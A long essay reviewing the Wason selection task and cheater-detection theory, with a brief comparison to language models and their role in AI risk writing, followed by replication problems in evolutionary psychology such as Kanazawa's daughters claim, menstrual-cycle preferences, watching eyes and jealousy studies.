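If P stands for "vowel" and Q for "even number", the rule is "if P then Q", and only a card with P on one side and not-Q on the other breaks it. The right answer is to turn over the A (P) and the 7 (not-Q), because the A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule because the rule applies only to vowels. The 4 can't break it either, because an even number can go with any letter.

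Most people choose A and 4, or only A. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) puts the usual success rate for versions with letters and numbers at 4 to 10%.

Now suppose you work in a bar and have to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Four cards each show a customer's drink or age: beer, Coke, 25 and 16. The structure is the same as before, but about 75% of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

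Everyday subject matter isn't enough to produce this improvement. Rules about which drink goes with which food don't help, and rules such as "If I go to Boston, then I take the subway" help only in some experiments. Cosmides counted 19 earlier experiments with everyday rules like these, and only three had found a large improvement. But all 16 experiments that instead used rules like the drinking-age law had found one. The usual explanation at the time was that people remembered coming across under-age drinkers, so a counterexample came easily to mind.

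### Cassava root and tattoos

Cosmides thought people found the drinking-age problem easy because the law has the structure of an exchange, in which people must meet a requirement to get a benefit. In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argue that our ancestors have exchanged goods and favours for at least two million years. They add that exchange, unlike writing or growing yams, exists in every culture and shows no sign of having spread from a few places.

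Game theory explains why cheating matters so much. Suppose that a favour costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and that after each meeting two people will meet again with probability w. Each does the other a favour at every meeting, but stops for good if the other fails to return it. An honest person gains b − c each time, which comes to (b − c)/(1 − w) on average over the whole relationship. A cheat gains b once and then nothing. Honesty pays better if

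wb > c

If a favour helps the recipient three times as much as it sets back the giver, honesty is the better strategy as long as the chance of another meeting is above one in three. But the calculation assumes that people notice when someone has cheated them. If they don't, cheats do better than everyone else and exchange can't evolve. People therefore need some way to detect cheats. The calculation leaves open whether they need a special mechanism for it, and Cosmides expected experiments to decide that.

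To rule out memory, she invented rules that her subjects could never have come across. One was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. She put each rule into two stories. In one, cassava root was a rationed benefit, and a man needed the tattoo to qualify for it. The other suggested that tattooed men might live where cassava was easier to get. Among 24 Harvard students, 75% chose P and not-Q when the story made the rule an exchange, and 21% when it didn't.

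Cosmides tested whether exchange just helps people to think logically by switching the halves of the rule, so that it became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The men who might be cheating are still the one eating cassava root and the one without a tattoo, but their cards are now Q and not-P. A student who followed formal logic would choose P and not-Q, the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava root, neither of whom can have cheated.

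Cosmides ran four experiments with 24 students in each. Two experiments used the original order and two used the switched order. In each pair, one rule was a law and the other was a private trade. The ranges below cover the experiments that used each type of rule.

| Type of rule | Chose P and not-Q | Chose not-P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange, original order | 71–75% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar exchange, switched order | 0–4% | 67–75% |
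| Unfamiliar rule without exchange | 12–25% | 0–4% |
| Familiar rule about transport | 38–58% | 0% |
| Letters and numbers | 12–33% | 0% |

The results are very hard to explain by memory. Students did as well on an unfamiliar rule about tattoos and cassava root as a similar group had done on the drinking-age law, and better than they did on familiar rules about transport. No memory theory had predicted that anyone would choose not-P and Q.

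The switched rules also show that people don't apply textbook logic to a rule's exact words. They may first work out what the rule means. "If you pay, you get the benefit" is a natural way to say that only those who pay *may* have it, and on that reading someone who takes it without paying has broken the rule. Cosmides agreed that people silently add the "may" and attributed this to the same evolved mechanism, but ordinary knowledge of how such rules work would also explain it.

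She also acknowledged that her experiments did not test how the mechanism develops. They could show that adults reason about exchange in a special way, but not whether people are born prepared to do so.

### Employers, hut guards and the Shiwiar

If people look for cheats rather than logical violations, their choice of cards should depend on whose side they are on. In 1992 Gigerenzer and Hug tested this with the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Of the people asked to imagine being the employee, 75% chose the cards for the person who had worked at the weekend and the one who had got no day off. Of those asked to imagine being the employer, 61% chose the cards for the person who hadn't worked at the weekend and the one who had taken a day off.

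Gigerenzer and Hug also separated the effect of exchange from the effect of looking for cheats. In one of their tests, the rule was that hikers who spend the night in a mountain hut must bring up a bundle of firewood. When people imagined being a guard looking for rule-breakers, 89% chose P and not-Q, compared with 53% when they imagined being a visitor trying to find out whether the hut had this rule. The rule was an exchange in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the search for cheats. It could also come from the change in the question, since catching rule-breakers is a different task from finding out whether a rule exists.

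Students in rich countries are a poor sample of humanity, so Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave the task to the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Their 2002 paper reported that the Shiwiar chose the cards that could reveal a cheater as often as Harvard students did. The Shiwiar chose the other cards more often than the students did, but were still more than twice as likely to pick a card if it was relevant to cheating.

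The sample was small, but the result makes it unlikely that people learn to look for cheats through Western schooling or written laws. Children everywhere could still learn it from experience if people trade favours in every society.

### Permission

In 1985, Cheng and Holyoak spelled out the general rules about permission that they thought people learn. One is that if you want to take an action, you must satisfy its precondition. Another is that if you haven't satisfied the precondition, you must not take the action. Someone who reasons this way will check the person who took the action and the person who hasn't met the precondition, whether or not anyone benefits. They also tested an abstract rule that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", and 61% of answers were correct, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers.

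The two theories make different predictions about permission rules that don't ration a benefit. Cosmides wrote a rule that students assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In one story, Grover High was the better school and living in Grover City was a burden. In the other, the schools and towns were equally good, and the authorities needed the rule to send the right number of teachers to each school. Among Stanford students, 75% of those who read the first story chose P and not-Q, compared with 30% of those who read the second. When Cosmides switched the halves of the rule, 65% picked the possible cheats in the first story, and nobody picked the corresponding cards in the second.

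This is strong evidence against Cheng and Holyoak's theory, at least as they stated it. It is weaker evidence for a cheater detector, because the first story also suggested that someone might have broken the rule on purpose, while the second suggested that someone might have made a careless mistake. People may just be more interested in deliberate wrongdoing.

Cosmides's definition of a social contract is also broad, covering any rule that makes people "pay a cost (or meet a requirement)" to get a benefit. The drinking-age law fits only because of the words in brackets, since reaching a certain age isn't a cost. She even counted Cheng and Holyoak's empty rule as a social contract, reasoning that people only need permission for things they want to do. If so, most everyday permission rules are social contracts too, and the two theories differ only on unusual cases like the school rule without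 a benefit.

### Costs, benefits and rubber gloves

Ken Manktelow and David Over found in 1990 that people also do well on the task when the rule is that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves, even though a nurse who forgets her gloves hasn't cheated anybody. The following year, Manktelow and Over proposed that people look for the outcomes that matter to the person whose point of view they have taken. If a mother tells her son that he may go out to play once he has tidied his room, she worries that he will go out without tidying it, while he worries that he will tidy it and still have to stay in.

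A simple way to express this idea is that people turn over a card when

pv > k

where p is the probability that the other side reveals a violation, v is how much it matters to catch that violation, and k is the trouble of checking. This would explain the results with employers and employees and with rubber gloves, without treating cheating as special. It also predicts that people's choices will change gradually as violations become less likely. Kris Kirby reported this in 1994 with the drinking-age rule, when he found that people were less inclined to check a four-year-old for beer than a 19-year-old. Neither child nor teenager has met the requirement, so a mechanism that checks everyone who hasn't met it should pick out both.

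Cosmides and Tooby explained the gloves result by proposing another evolved mechanism, one for managing hazards. In *No interpretation without representation*, Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) were surprised that critics saw such results as a refutation, because they had never claimed that people reason well only about exchange and had expected to find mechanisms for other ancestral problems. Their position is consistent, but it lets them explain any new improvement in performance by adding a mechanism, so they need evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

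The best evidence of that kind comes from a single patient, R.M., who had damage on both sides of his brain to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and the front of the temporal lobes. The damage had also disconnected both amygdalae. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues reported that he solved 70% of problems about precautions, roughly the same as 37 healthy people. He solved only 39% of problems about social contracts, whereas the healthy group did equally well on both types. The set had 23 precaution rules and 18 social contracts, so his scores correspond to about 16 and 7 correct answers.

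Someone who relied on one general ability to reason about rules and permissions should have done badly on both types. R.M.'s scores are therefore a problem for Cheng and Holyoak's theory, but less of one for Manktelow and Over's. A single process may have used both his sense of how much cheating matters and his sense of physical danger, and he may have lost only the first. A patient with the opposite pattern would make two separate mechanisms much more likely.

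### What is the speaker getting at?

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the task mostly measures how people understand what someone tells them. According to their relevance theory, listeners look for an interpretation that teaches them something worthwhile for little mental effort. When someone says "if P then Q" about an unfamiliar topic, listeners naturally take it to mean that there are some Ps and that they are Qs, so they look at the P and Q cards. With the drinking-age law, however, everybody already knows that adults drink beer, so the law's purpose must be to forbid something, and the idea of an under-age drinker comes easily to mind. People therefore look at the beer and the 16-year-old.

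This theory predicts that a purely factual rule will be easy too if the story makes a counterexample interesting. Sperber and his colleagues wrote such a story about a sect leader who faces rumours that virgins in his community are having babies by artificial insemination. He dismisses the rumours and says that if a woman has a child, she has had sex. Most people who read the story correctly checked the woman with a child and the woman who hadn't had sex. The story involves no exchange, so social contract theory doesn't explain why they did so well.

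Jerry Fodor made a simpler objection in 2000. "If someone drinks beer, she is over 20" makes a factual claim, and one teenager with a beer makes it false. "If someone drinks beer, she *must* be over 20" imposes a duty, which still holds when teenagers break it. People given the first rule have to work out what would make it false, while people given the second take the rule for granted and check whether those it applies to are obeying it. On this view, these are different logical problems, so it is a mistake to credit the difference in scores to a cheater detector. In *A cheater-detection module?*, the anthropologist Scott Atran describes the same contrast. People usually fail with "If P, then Q" and succeed with "If P, then must Q", and evolutionary psychologists overwhelmingly attribute this to a mechanism for social contracts or cheating.

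Fodor is right that many experiments mixed up these two kinds of rule. But the word "must" alone doesn't make a problem easy. The school rule contained it in both of Cosmides's stories, yet only 30% of people solved the one about allocating teachers. Students also did well without the word, scoring about as high on private trades whose wording did not include it.

### Potatoes for corn

Fiddick and colleagues tried to settle their dispute with relevance theorists by removing the rule from the task. They asked 60 people to imagine being a South American farmer who takes his spare potatoes to a neighbouring village. For half of them, each villager offered a deal: "If you give me some potatoes, then I will give you some corn." For the other half, the villager said "I want some potatoes" and the farmer said "I want some corn." The cards showed whether the farmer had given each villager potatoes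 and whether the villager had given him corn or nothing, and participants had to say which villagers might have cheated him.

With the full offer, 67% of people chose the villager who had received potatoes and the one who had given nothing, compared with 50% with only the two wishes. Choosing a combination of cards at random would give that answer about 6% of the time. Fiddick and colleagues concluded that people don't need an "if" to look for cheats. They found no significant difference between the two versions, but with only 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference of 20 or 30 percentage points.

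They also argued that relevance theory makes the wrong prediction about trades. People offer a trade because they want it to happen, so the interesting outcome should be that potatoes and corn both change hands. Subjects should then choose P and Q, but only one subject did so when given the full offer.

Sperber and Girotto replied in 2002 that the experiment was no longer a selection task, because without the conditional people only have to decide who might belong to a category, which is easy. Suppose the cards say "man", "woman", "married" and "unmarried", each describing one person. To find out who might be a bachelor, you check the man and the unmarried person. Nobody would conclude from this that you have an evolved bachelor detector. Similarly, a cheat is someone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement, so anyone who understands the word knows which cards to check.

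Sperber had defended massive modularity himself, but he and Girotto said that evolutionary psychologists relied almost entirely on a task that couldn't test their hypothesis. Their chapter *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* concludes that nobody had yet tested whether people have an evolved ability to detect cheats.

This is the most damaging criticism of the potato experiment, and it also applies to many earlier ones, because they often asked people directly who had cheated. It explains R.M.'s results less easily. If the task only requires people to understand a word, he should have done as well with cheats as with people in danger, unless the damage affected his concept of cheating in particular.

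In 2010 Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby used the school rule again to separate the effects of benefit, intent and ease of cheating, which Cosmides's original stories had combined. Performance fell when the people who might break the rule had nothing to gain, when violations were likely to be innocent mistakes, and when cheating would have been hard. The wording of the rule and the duty it imposed stayed the same, so neither Fodor's distinction nor a general permission schema explains the pattern.

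These are the best experiments in the series because they test whether people detect cheating in particular, rather than broken rules in general. But Manktelow and Over could accept nearly all of the results. A deliberate violation for personal gain is worth more trouble to catch than an accidental one, and when cheating is difficult, people are less likely to find any. In the inequality above, Cosmides and her colleagues had lowered v or p. To choose between the theories, researchers would need cases in which somebody cheats but it hardly matters, or in which nobody cheats but a violation matters a great deal. The rubber gloves problem is a case of the second kind, and people do well on it.

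### 228 experiments

Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird published a meta-analysis of 228 selection-task experiments in 2018. It confirmed that people choose the right cards much more often when a rule concerns what someone may or must do than when it connects letters and numbers.

Ragni and colleagues also examined whether people choose cards separately or in combination. If half of subjects chose P, half chose not-Q, and the choices were independent, a quarter would choose both. They found that the choices were not independent, because answers clustered in a few combinations. This counts against any theory in which people assess one card at a time, including the simple version of the cost-benefit account given above.

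Their own explanation is that people first pick cards that match what the rule mentions, and some then look for a counterexample. Subject matter helps when it makes a counterexample easy to think of. Johnson-Laird had long argued that people reason by imagining possibilities, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, the theory covers abstract, factual and social rules with one process, whereas social contract theory was meant to explain only one group of them.

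A cheater detector could be the part of such a process that brings the counterexample to mind so quickly when someone might be cheating. The experiments provide good evidence that adults are quick to spot people who deliberately break a rule for their own gain, even in a completely unfamiliar setting. They also provide some evidence, mostly from R.M., that this ability is partly separate from reasoning about danger, but very little about whether it is innate.

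### Language models and the four cards

Language models have no evolutionary history of social exchange, so they make an interesting comparison with people. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave the selection task to several models and to people. Both did poorly, and the people did so poorly at first that the researchers recruited a second group and offered a bonus for good performance. All the models did better with realistic rules, as people do. Some models also improved when the rules contained made-up nouns, which is hard to explain by familiarity.

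S. M. Seals and Valerie Shalin found less resemblance to human reasoning in a 2024 paper. The models they tested did poorly on the standard problems, and changes in content and presentation often affected them differently from people. Both studies used models much weaker at logic than the leading systems of 2026, so the overall scores are out of date. The effect of subject matter is more informative here than the number of problems a model can solve.

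Dasgupta and colleagues showed at least that a learned system can do better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones without an inherited mechanism for each subject. Cosmides had argued that general-purpose learning could not plausibly account for the pattern in people. This advantage is part of that pattern, and the system showed it despite starting with no knowledge of rules.

The comparison is weak because people wrote the text the models learned from. If humans have a cheater detector, it has influenced many stories, laws and complaints, and a model could pick up its effects by imitation. The training text probably also includes discussions of the drinking-age problem that give the answer. So a model that reasons like a person doesn't show that people learned to reason the way the model did.

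An advantage for realistic rules is also a much broader effect than the one Cosmides claimed. Her theory depends on finer differences between exchanges and other permissions, between original and switched rules, and between people who cheat and people who make mistakes. A model that reproduced all of these differences with newly invented rules would be more relevant to her theory, especially if its developers had removed most descriptions of trade and cheating from its training text. If the pattern survived that removal, it would be hard to argue that only a specialised mechanism could produce it. If it disappeared, that would show that the model had to learn about exchange from examples, but not that a child does.

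### The task in AI risk writing

None of the six arguments about AI uses the selection task as a premise. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks describes a different experiment by Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. They mostly proposed sets that fitted their first guess. Yudkowsky used this to warn that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and his warning doesn't depend on where that habit came from.

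The selection task influenced AI risk arguments indirectly. Cosmides and Tooby's long chapter on it appeared in *The Adapted Mind*, the 1992 book from which Yudkowsky took the Integrated Causal Model. Their work was evolutionary psychology's leading example of an evolutionary hypothesis about reasoning that made surprising predictions and apparently outperformed rival hypotheses in experiments. A reader who accepted it had a concrete reason to believe the more general claim that human social thinking depends on inherited, specialised mechanisms, which an AI would lack unless somebody built them in.

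If the cheater detector turned out not to exist, that reader should be less confident in the general claim. But an argument about AI that relies only on the observation that people resent cheats and are good at spotting them would be unaffected, because proponents of every theory of the selection task accept that observation.

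## How did other evolutionary psychology findings replicate?

Psychologists can easily reproduce the main results of the selection task, but they argue about what causes them. Researchers failed to replicate some other well-known findings in evolutionary psychology when they used larger samples. Other findings have replicated in dozens of countries.

Even when a finding replicates, its evolutionary explanation may be wrong. Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), including David Buss, defend the field in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*. They accept that an experiment can show that a mental mechanism exists and works as predicted, but can't directly show that it evolved by selection. A successful replication therefore leaves other explanations possible, such as the theory that men and women differ because societies give them different roles.

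### Why small studies find large effects

A small study with noisy measurements produces estimates that are far too high or far too low. Journals prefer statistically significant results, which usually means estimates at least two standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical distance by which chance moves an estimate). If the standard error is large, only a very large estimate can pass this test, so a small real effect gets published only when chance has exaggerated it. Researchers also have many choices about which groups to compare, whom to exclude and which outcome to report. If they make these choices after seeing the data, they are more likely to get a publishable result by chance, even if they are honest. A larger study with a plan fixed in advance then finds a much smaller effect or none.

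In 2007 Satoshi Kanazawa of the London School of Economics claimed that beautiful parents have more daughters. He reasoned that beauty helps daughters reproduce more than it helps sons, so selection should have made attractive parents more likely to have girls. His data came from an American survey of 2,972 people, each rated for attractiveness from 1 to 5. Among the first-born children of people with the top rating, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time.

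The statistician Andrew Gelman and the sociologist David Weakliem criticised the claim in *American Scientist* in 2009. Gelman (2009) called it "a silly story", but it is a useful example because other research shows roughly how large the effect could be. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that race, birth order, season and the parents' age shift the proportion of girls by amounts ranging from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points. Famine and severe poverty shift it by up to 3 points. Any effect of beauty, measured with a subjective rating, is probably well under 1 point.

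Kanazawa's comparison had a standard error of 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than 6.5 points would have been statistically significant. Gelman and Carlin calculate that if the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from such a study would exaggerate it by a factor of about 25 on average and have roughly a 40% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result would still exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

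With n parents in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about

0.5 × √(2/n)

To measure a 0.3-percentage-point difference in the share of daughters with a standard error half that size, a researcher would need about 222,000 attractive parents and as many unattractive ones. Kanazawa later reported that attractive parents also had more daughters in a British survey, but that survey began with about 17,000 babies, far too few for this precision.

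He also had several comparisons to choose from. Gelman (2013), in *Of beauty, sex, and power*, counts five natural ways to divide the ratings and four ways to summarise them over time, or 20 combinations. If the 20 tests were independent and beauty had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. When Gelman used all five ratings together, the proportion of girls rose by 1.5 percentage points for each step up in rating, but this was not significant (the standard error was 1.4). The Big Questions' *Beauty's Daughter* (2010) adds that only about 350 people had the top rating, and that those one step below it had unusually many sons.

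Gelman tested the idea that beautiful people have more daughters on *People* magazine's annual lists of the 50 most beautiful people. Those on the 1995 list had 32 girls and 24 boys, and those on the 1996 list had 45 girls and 35 boys. Together, 56.6% of the children were girls, which was almost statistically significant. But those on the 1997 list had 24 girls and 35 boys, and over the six lists from 1995 to 2000 the figure was 47.7%, slightly below the normal 48.5%.

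Even a real effect would have told us little about evolution. Gelman points out that people may see members of wealthy, dominant groups as beautiful, and that power may help sons more than daughters. By that argument, beautiful parents should have more sons.

### How much of the field has this problem?

Nobody has repeated a random sample of evolutionary psychology experiments, so estimates for the whole field are indirect. Soto and Schimmack (2024), in *2024 Replicability Report for the Journal ‘Evolution and Human Behavior’*, applied a method called z-curve, which uses the strength of a journal's significant results to estimate what share of tests would have been significant if researchers had published everything. In this journal, 64% of the published tests were significant, but z-curve gave an estimate of 28%, which suggests that many unsuccessful tests were never published.

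Soto and Schimmack conclude that between 28% and 71% of the journal's significant studies would produce significant results again if researchers repeated them exactly, with the same sample sizes. *Replicability Report for the Journal 'Evolutionary Psychology'* (2024), their companion study, puts the range for *Evolutionary Psychology* at 49% to 72%. These ranges are wide, and a computer program extracted the tests without separating important tests from routine ones. Even so, the ranges show that a reader shouldn't accept a single significant result from these journals without a replication.

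Few direct replications exist to check these estimates against. FORRT's replication database page *Evolution and Human Behavior* lists only eight studies from that journal, several of which have failed replication attempts. Researchers may prefer to retest findings they already doubt, so we can't infer a failure rate from the list.

The journal estimates don't support a claim by evolutionary psychologists, carried by Nordot, that the replication crisis has left their field "relatively unaffected". The estimates also don't show that the field does worse than social psychology, because neither report measures both fields.

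Both reports distinguish strong results from weak ones. Soto and Schimmack consider the findings on sex differences in sexual attitudes and behaviour robust, but those on changes over the menstrual cycle questionable.

### Masculine faces and the menstrual cycle

According to the "dual-mating" hypothesis, women benefit from a reliable partner but can sometimes get better genes for their children from another man. *No evidence that women using oral contraceptives have weaker preferences* explains how this applies to faces. A masculine face may indicate a strong, heritable immune system, but also less willingness to invest in a relationship. The hypothesis therefore predicts that women will prefer masculine faces more strongly on days when they can conceive.

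In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues seemed to confirm this in studies of a few dozen women each. A year earlier, other researchers had reported a similar shift towards symmetrical men. By 2014 two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier research, had reached different conclusions. Kelly Gildersleeve and colleagues analysed 134 effects from 50 studies and found small shifts towards supposed signs of good genes when women judged men as short-term partners, but none for long-term partners. Wendy Wood and colleagues analysed 58 studies and found no significant shift. Neither team was neutral, since Gildersleeve's included a leading researcher on cycle effects and Wood had helped to develop the rival social-role theory.

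Many of the original studies relied on women's memory of their last period, and researchers counted different days as fertile. Combining the studies could not fix these problems, so researchers needed better measurements. Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes*, repeatedly tested 584 women and measured the hormones in their saliva. They found no compelling evidence that a woman's preference for masculine faces changed with her hormones. In another 2018 study, Julia Jünger and colleagues used urine tests to identify the fertile days of 157 women. The women found men in general more attractive on those days, but not masculine men in particular.

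A comparison of women at different stages of life gives the hypothesis little support. Marcinkowska, Jasienska and Prokop (2017), in *A Comparison of Masculinity Facial Preference*, surveyed 3,720 women. Those with regular cycles preferred masculine faces more than breastfeeding or post-menopausal women did, as we might expect if fertility mattered. But pregnant women, who can't conceive, also preferred masculine faces more than those two groups did.

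Steven Gangestad, one of the hypothesis's originators, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that the early claims had been "too bullish", though they still doubted that the effect was zero for every male trait. Costello and colleagues go further and count the original hypothesis among the field's refuted ideas. They also cite genetic studies of past generations in which only 1 to 2% of children had a father other than the presumed one. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, as they acknowledge, because nobody had worked out what rate it predicts and jealous partners may have prevented some affairs.

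In 2013 Kristina Durante and colleagues extended the idea to politics, reporting a 17-percentage-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Gelman and Carlin observe that support for Barack Obama had varied by only 7 points in total during the 2012 campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, a statistically significant result from a study of this design would exaggerate it almost tenfold and have a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction.

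Costello and colleagues describe another failed hypothesis that was theoretically doubtful before anyone collected data. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that genes associated with male homosexuality might persist because gay men help their relatives to raise children. By Hamilton's rule, a man who has two fewer children would have to make up for it by helping at least four nieces or nephews survive who otherwise wouldn't have. Studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States found that gay men did not report investing more in their relatives' children than other men did. Some studies in Samoa and Mexico did find that males who are attracted to men were more generous uncles, but no study has found nearly as much help as the hypothesis requires.

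### Thoughts of romance

Another line of research started from the theory that men display wealth and daring to attract women. Experimenters put people in a romantic frame of mind and then asked them about money or risk. According to Replicability Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016), the methods ranged from showing images too briefly for people to notice consciously to having them imagine a romantic scenario for several minutes. Researchers usually predicted that men would respond more strongly, for example by wanting to buy more expensive and conspicuous things.

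David Shanks and colleagues published a meta-analysis of these studies in 2015, along with eight new experiments. They plotted each earlier study's result against its precision. Chance should scatter the results of small studies on both sides of the true effect, but these clustered on the side that supported the theory, and the less precise studies found larger effects. None of the eight new experiments, which had over 1,600 participants in total, reproduced the effect.

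Researchers who had published such findings objected that Shanks had used weak romantic cues. His team answered that these critics had confused different measures, and asked them to run large, preregistered experiments. That is a fair request, because a failed replication can always have a flaw that the original lacked. New findings of this kind continue to appear. *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women* (Dolan, 2025) reports that romantic cues made men more reluctant to abandon a bad investment. The theory of male display has nothing to explain until someone can reliably produce the basic effect.

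### Watching eyes

In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that people playing a money game were more generous when the computer screen showed a pair of stylised eyes, even though they knew that nobody could identify them. As Nettle (2013) explains, the result suggested that people have an automatic mechanism for detecting a gaze and protecting their reputation, and that very crude images can trigger it. The finding seemed to be direct evidence for the mismatch explanation of generosity to strangers.

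The following year, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures of eyes above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks with eyes as in weeks with flowers.

*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reported two meta-analyses of this research. One combined 26 experiments, with 2,700 participants according to the British Psychological Society, and found no effect on how much people gave. The other found no effect on how many people gave anything.

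In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) replied that the analysis had deliberately excluded settings like his coffee room. He accepted that the effect had proved fragile in economic games, where researchers had first found it, but thought it might be real elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced behaviour such as littering and theft by 35%.

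But not all the field evidence is favourable. *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pictures of eyes made people clean their hands before treating a patient. The participants didn't know that anyone was checking, and the pictures had no effect.

Eyes may therefore discourage bad behaviour without encouraging generosity. But the effect on bad behaviour is a poor test of the evolutionary explanation, because sensible inferences could also produce it. A poster of eyes beside a bicycle rack may lead a thief to suspect a camera, and one above an honesty box reminds people that somebody cares whether they pay. The original experiment was interesting because it seemed to rule out such inferences, but its result didn't hold up.

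### What men and women want in a partner

In 1989 Buss published a survey of 10,047 people in 37 cultures. In all but one culture, women valued a partner's financial prospects significantly more than men did. Men preferred a younger wife in every culture, and in nearly all of them men valued good looks significantly more than women did. Both sexes cared a great deal about kindness and intelligence, so these were differences of emphasis.

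Kathryn Walter and colleagues repeated the research with 14,399 people in 45 countries, a scale at which few psychology findings have been replicated. In 2020 they reported the same four differences. Men cared more about looks and youth, and women cared more about money and maturity.

The explanation for this finding is more controversial. In 1999 Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argued that women look for wealthy husbands where they have little chance to earn money themselves. They reanalysed Buss's data and found a smaller sex difference in the preference for earning power in countries where women had more equal status. Walter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their new data. In more equal countries, couples were closer in age, but equality didn't reliably predict the other sex differences.

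This counts against the simplest form of social-role theory. It doesn't rule the theory out, because men earn more than women on average almost everywhere, and a preference that responds to this gap could also be universal. Age preferences are better evidence for Buss. Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported in 1996 that teenage boys were most attracted to women a few years older than themselves. If men had merely learned that a husband should be older than his wife, boys should prefer younger girls. A preference for women near their most fertile age explains both the boys' preference and adult men's preference for younger women.

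People may also be poor judges of their own preferences. In a 2025 study of 10,358 people in 43 countries, Paul Eastwick and colleagues compared what people said they wanted with the traits that predicted how they felt about actual partners. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, and men underestimated it. Both sexes, and women especially, underestimated the importance of attractiveness. The sex differences in stated preferences are very reliable, but they exaggerate the differences in whom people actually like. Costello and colleagues cite other work in which stated preferences influenced people's choice of partner, and concede that predictions about divorce have had mixed results.

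### Jealousy

Because a man can unknowingly raise another man's child, while a woman knows which children are hers, Buss and his colleagues inferred that men should be more afraid of a partner's sexual infidelity and women should be more afraid of losing a partner's love and resources. In 1992 they asked 202 students whether they would be more upset by a partner having passionate sex with someone else or forming a deep emotional attachment. Sixty per cent of the men chose sex, compared with 17% of the women.

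Critics thought that forcing people to choose might have created the sex difference. In 2012, Brad Sagarin and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of studies in which people rated each kind of infidelity on a scale. The difference remained, but the original question had made it look much larger. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and nearly the same size in seven studies of infidelities that had really happened. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has about a 57% chance of leaning further towards sexual jealousy than a randomly chosen woman.

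David DeSteno and Peter Salovey had offered another explanation in 1996. People may think a woman who sleeps with someone is probably in love with him, while a man can easily have sex without love. A man who hears of his partner's sexual infidelity then assumes he has lost her affection as well, so he has two reasons to be upset. This explanation requires only different beliefs about men and women, which people could learn. A modest average difference in ratings fits it about as well as it fits Buss's theory. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to tell people that there was sex without love, or love without sex, and check that they believe it.

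### Memory for survival

In 2007 James Nairne and colleagues asked students to imagine being stranded in the grasslands of a foreign country, without food or protection from predators. The students rated how relevant various words were to that situation. In a surprise test afterwards, they remembered more of the words than students who had rated them for pleasantness or for their relevance to moving house abroad. Nairne concluded that selection had tuned human memory to problems of survival.

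A 2018 meta-analysis by John Scofield, Erin Buchanan and Bogdan Kostic confirmed the effect. After corrections for missing negative results, the survival task explained about 6 to 9% of the variation in recall when different people did each task, a respectable size for a psychology experiment.

But the ancestral details seem unnecessary. Nicholas Soderstrom and David McCabe moved the scene to a city for some people and replaced the predators with zombies for others. People remembered words equally well with the city and the grasslands, and they remembered more with zombies than with predators, even though our ancestors never faced zombies. Meike Kroneisen and Edgar Erdfelder found that the advantage disappeared when the imaginary survivor had only one problem, finding drinking water. They argued that survival scenarios help because they make people think of many different uses for each object,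 which improves memory in other tasks too. The effect is real, but the evidence favours a general explanation over Nairne's.

### Danger to stepchildren

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that selection favoured parents who cared most about their own offspring. They thought that parental love restrains people under stress and that step-parents on average have less of it. They didn't think that killing stepchildren was an adaptation. In British data, they found that stepfathers killed young children at over 100 times the rate that genetic fathers did.

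Gavin Nobes and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2019 with updated homicide records and better estimates of how many children live with stepfathers. The ratio fell to about 16. Stepfathers of small children also tend to be young, and young men commit more violence of every kind. When Nobes's team took the fathers' age into account, the ratio for stepfathers living with the child was about 6. Stepchildren above the age of four were at no greater risk than other children.

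A sixfold difference is still large, although such killings are very rare in either kind of family. It fits Daly and Wilson's prediction, but their explanation has lost some of its support because the men's ages accounted for much of the original difference. Poverty, criminal records and short, unstable relationships may account for more. The most useful comparison would be between a man's genetic children and stepchildren living in the same home, because his age, income and temper would be the same for both.

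### The grief study in Yudkowsky's essays

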